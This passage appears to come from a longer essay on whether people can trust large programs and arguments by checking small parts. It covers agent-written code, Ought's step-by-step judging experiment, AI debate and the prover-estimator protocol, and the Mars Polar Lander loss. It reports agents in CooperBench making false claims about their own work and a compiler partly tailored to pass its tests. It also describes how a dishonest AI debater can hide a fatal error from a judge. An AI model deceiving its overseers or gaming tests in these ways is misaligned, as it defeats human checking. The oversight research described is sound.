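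Even so, the compiler became harder to change as it grew, and by the end a new feature often broke something elsewhere. Parnas judged the division of a program by how far a change spreads. Either the parts were tightly coupled or the agents' beliefs about them were wrong, and in Flint's terms both are failures of factorisation. Large programs written by people break in this way too, and Carlini doesn't compare the rates. Since the code is public, anyone could apply the method of MacCormack and colleagues to successive versions and measure whether changes could spread further as the compiler grew.

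There is less evidence about whether agents describe their code accurately. Lattner praised the compiler's documents without reporting how closely they matched the code. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory and depended on their own notes. They kept making progress, so the notes must have been of some use, but the agents could also read the code and run the tests. The cases in *CooperBench* are more worrying, because some of the agents' statements about their own work were false. Many of these were promises and progress reports sent to a partner mid-task, but documentation that others can check against the finished code may be more reliable.

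Lattner also found that parts of the compiler seemed designed to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expects it to do poorly on programs unlike those in its tests, and says the list of reported bugs appears to confirm this. This bears on Christiano's question of whether an artifact works because of its story or because of its evaluation. The compiler's overall plan comes from a story that compiler engineers have long believed for good reasons, but many details seem to be there because the tests passed.

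Flint's statement is therefore out of date for familiar kinds of program. Agents can build such a program, divide it in a standard way, describe the parts and rearrange them later. The statement still looks largely right about finding a good division for something new. People intervened when the standard plan was no longer enough. Carlini found a way to divide the work on the kernel, and Lin rewrote the instructions that had led to the wrong browser. Both cases come from early 2026, and the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how quickly such a limit can change.

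### A readable program from an unreadable model

A coding agent can write a program that people can read, but the model behind it is as hard to understand as any other trained network. Someone who reads the compiler's code learns how the compiler works, but very little about how Claude works or what it will write next.

This may not matter for a compiler. The finished compiler runs without Claude, so anyone can learn what it does by studying the code, without knowing where the code came from. Cursor's system of planners and workers is different because models make its decisions every time it runs. Readers of its code can learn which agents report to which, but not how a planner will divide the next project. Similarly, anyone reading the merged code can see that an agent never added the check it promised, but not why the agent said the check was there.

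The amount of code is a more practical obstacle. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about eight working weeks to read the compiler and more than two and a half years to read 1.6 million lines of the browser's code. At their peak, the agents were changing the browser about a thousand times an hour. People can understand a program this size only through abstraction layers, so a false description in one layer could go unnoticed for a long time.

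## Whether checking each part is enough to trust the whole

Flint limits the glue in each layer so that people can check a program one layer at a time. If that works, they could trust a program as large as Cursor's browser without reading all of it. Ought hoped for something similar in reasoning, where a bad outcome could only come from steps that people had endorsed. Both rely on the idea that people can trust the whole if every small piece has passed a check.

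### 781 small checks

Rafael Harth makes the idea precise in *Idealized Factored Cognition*. There, an explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the statement that together they imply the original. For merge sort, the list would cover single numbers, halving and merging, and the extra statement would be that a program built from parts like these sorts every list. A reader can check that extra statement without knowing how the merging function works.

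Each statement on the list can have its own explanation, and so on down to statements that a person can check directly. If every explanation lists five statements and there are four levels below the original one, the number of checks is:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

Somebody checks whether each of the 625 statements at the bottom is true, and whether each of the other 156 follows from the five statements below it. At fifteen minutes each, the checks take about 195 hours, or five working weeks. Many people can share them, because no check depends on the result of another.

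If all 781 statements pass and every check is correct, the original statement must be true. The method can therefore go wrong only if a check gives the wrong answer or is never done.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tried this kind of checking on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whichever it was, the expert then argued for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

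The judges saw one step of the argument at a time and did not see the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates into a score for each step and accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold.

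The analysis covers 49 arguments of just over four steps each. For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, and others saw a shorter argument in which quotations supported the main claim directly.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
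| Main claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The top two rows apparently include two arguments that the analysis otherwise leaves out. Somebody who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time.

The 69% figure is a best case, because Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. The experiment also doesn't show that subclaims helped, since the bottom two rows are so close. It does suggest that people who see only one step can catch some bad arguments.

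Under one of the less favourable settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its politically charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The error lay in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review.

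In another case, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Readers of the whole review could tell from hints, such as one character being a college graduate, but these were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. One reviewer conveyed that a film was good through a paragraph about the many small cruelties its heroine puts up with, and no single sentence in it is strong evidence of the film's quality.

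Ought suggested allowing rebuttals that make claims of their own, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but hadn't yet tried either. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they picked claims that suited arguments of this size. Claims chosen for other reasons would probably be harder to judge.

### How small doubts add up

Judging an argument by its weakest step ignores the number of steps. Suppose an argument has five necessary steps, each independently 80% likely to be sound. Every step passes a threshold of 50%, but the chance that all five are sound is only 0.8^5, or about 33%. With 100 necessary steps that are each 99% likely to be sound, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 781 such steps, it is about one in 2,600. For a 95% chance that all 781 are sound, each step could have at most about a one in 15,000 chance of being wrong.

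These figures depend heavily on the doubts being independent. If the 100 steps share a single possible cause of failure, they are either all sound or all unsound, and the chance that they are all sound is 99%. At the other extreme, exactly one of the 100 steps is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step is still 99% likely to be sound, but the argument is certain to fail. A judge who sees only one step can't tell these situations apart.

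Asking more people about each step helps only if they don't share the same mistakes, as with the voting agents in the million-step puzzle. Ought's judges shared a tendency to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. More judges would have made that average more precise but wouldn't have corrected the bias.

### A flaw that nobody can find

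People can easily construct an argument that certainly contains one false step without anyone knowing where it is. Researchers discovered this while studying AI debate, a supervision method that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. In the relevant version, one system divides its argument into subclaims and its opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something the person can check. In the tree of 781 statements, a debate follows a single path of five statements.

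*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the appeal with a large change to a program. The AI system reviewing the change claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the change traces the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library function. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

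Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no solution to them.

The standard example uses a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and a widely used form of encryption relies on how hard they are to find. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters know that exactly one range does, but neither knows which. If the opponent guesses, it has a one in ten chance of picking that range, and the dishonest debater then divides the chosen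 range into ten more. After twenty rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the range with the factor every time is one in 10^20.

The judge could also run the quick test, which would soon settle this debate. The example still matters because other questions may have the same structure but no quick test that the judge can run.

Making every check isn't feasible either. If x has 600 digits, there are about 10^300 possible factors to rule out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the general reason. An argument may be short in a form an AI system can judge, but far too long for the system to write out in steps a person can judge. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and others required the complete argument anyway. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

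### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. One system, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. After the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each, the prover chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that isn't divided further, which a person judges. The prover's reward is proportional to the error in the estimator's probability, but if the prover names the wrong direction, it loses that amount instead.

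Suppose that the prover makes its false claim about x, and that the person can afford to check only one of the ten ranges. The estimator says that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can profit only if it has information about the ranges that the estimator lacks. But the estimator may use somewhat more computing power than the prover and can consult a copy of the prover, so it can allow for whatever the prover can detect without having to find the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average winnings from wrong answers as close to zero as required.

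An estimator can use the same odds against an honest prover. Suppose x is prime. The estimator gives the main claim a 50% chance and each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, but says that exactly one range must contain a factor. The prover says that 50% is too low. At this level, the protocol compares 50% with the chance implied by the estimator's own odds for the ranges, which is zero, so the prover loses 0.5. It can then win back only 0.1 on whichever range it picks.

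The protocol solves this by raising the stakes at each level by an amount that depends on ρ, a number that measures how far doubts about the parts can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. When all ten ranges have to be free of factors, ρ is 10. If the stakes at the bottom are ten times higher, the honest prover wins 1 there, which more than offsets its loss of 0.5.

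Arguments are more stable if their parts back each other up. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs every part, ρ equals the number of parts.

The protocol works well only if ρ is small. Take a tree with five subclaims per level and four levels below the main claim. If all five are always necessary, ρ is 5. If three are enough and four are true, ρ is 2, because two of the four would have to be wrong for the claim above them to lose its support. The proof guarantees that the prover will answer more than 95% of questions correctly if, for nearly all questions, the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim itself. Each of these two conditions may fail for at most one question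 in 3,200 when ρ is 2, and one in 312,500 when ρ is 5.

The extra computing power the estimator needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. One factor in the proof's upper limit on this is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. Trained systems might need far less than this limit, but it is too large for the proof to be useful for an argument with dozens of subclaims per level.

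When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can win even if the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this because they would rather reject a good argument than accept a bad one. For code, they suggest that the prover supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. The overlap makes the evidence more robust, but it doesn't change the program, which can still fail because of a single wrong line.

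In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the guarantee itself because an earlier version had defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors had found the error. A mathematical proof is perhaps the purest case of trusting a whole because each small step has been checked, and here the error was in a definition that the rest of the proof relied on.

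### The Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and nobody heard from it again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines probably shut down too early because the software registered the unfolding of the legs as touchdown. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators couldn't rule out other causes, but they had little doubt about this one.

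Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and registered a touchdown if any one sensor gave two positive readings in a row. It was then supposed to switch off the engines so that they wouldn't keep firing on the ground.

The legs unfolded about a minute before the lander was due to reach a height of 40 metres. In most tests, the jolt of unfolding made a sensor give a false signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds couldn't produce two positive readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on timing, and a signal of 12 milliseconds would produce two positive readings about one time in five. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum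 chamber, each time at least one leg gave a signal that would have shut down the engines.

The software started reading the sensors well before they were needed, but it wasn't allowed to switch off the engines until the radar detected a height of 40 metres. At that height, the software checked the sensors and ignored any that were still giving a positive reading. The false signal had stopped by then, so every sensor passed. But the software had stored the earlier result and never cleared it, so it had a record of a touchdown from a sensor that appeared healthy, and it cut the engines. The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 20 metres per second. On the next lander, engineers fixed the problem with one line of code that clears the stored result.

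The system requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. Someone left this sentence out when copying the requirements into the software specification, as JPL's side-by-side comparison of the two documents shows. The sentence also gave no reason for the rule, so even a programmer who had read it might not have thought of false signals from the legs. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had revealed these signals. Two weeks later, programmers and engineers went through the touchdown code together, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there.

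The software passed its tests, including one in which a sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. It arguably met its specification, which required two consecutive readings from a good sensor. The legs unfolded as they should, and the sensors responded to movement.

NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, before the lander reached Mars. More than fifty senior experts at JPL then looked for ways the lander could fail, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as one of them. The contractor's account of how the software worked and had been tested reassured them. In Flint's terms, they relied on a simple but inaccurate story about the software.

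### Checking how the parts interact

Cases like this one lead to a general objection to trusting a system because its parts have been checked. Even if every part meets its specification, the whole can still fail because of how the parts interact. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and checking each part separately cannot establish it.

One can reply that people can specify and check an interaction like anything else. JPL concluded that if the software had been required to ignore signals from the unfolding legs, a test of the software alone would have caught the mistake. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) likewise concludes that software requirements must include the false signals that hardware is known to produce, and engineers must test for them.

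Harth's form supports this reply because his explanations always include the claim that the parts together imply the whole. For the lander, the claim would have been that if the legs, the sensors and the software all met their specifications, the engines would keep running until the lander reached the ground. That claim was false. A tree of 781 checks includes 156 of this kind, so somebody who examined only the parts would have skipped a fifth of the checks.

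The harder problem is making such a check correctly. Somebody had to know both that unfolding the legs disturbed the sensors and that the software stored what it read, and apparently no one did. Any two parts of a system might interact, and the 625 parts at the bottom of the tree form 195,000 pairs. The tree needs only 781 checks, on the assumption that parts in different branches affect each other only in ways that the descriptions higher up mention. This assumption is Simon's near-decomposability, and it did not hold for the legs and the software. The judges of the film reviews had a similar problem, because the hints that would have corrected them were in parts of the review that nobody had quoted.

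Testing the whole system can reveal an interaction nobody has thought of. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the lander's legs with the touchdown software running. The sensors had been wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so the software received no signal from them. After correcting the wiring, technicians pushed up on the feet and confirmed that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again. JPL says repeating the test might have exposed the fault. Engineers found it by accident while testing the next lander. One of them pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out.

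Engineers can't always test the whole system. Most of the gaps that JPL found in the lander's testing were in the last three phases of the flight, when it hung from its parachute, fired its engines and touched down. These were also the hardest phases to reproduce on Earth, so the engineers had to rely on checking the parts separately more than they did for the rest of the flight.
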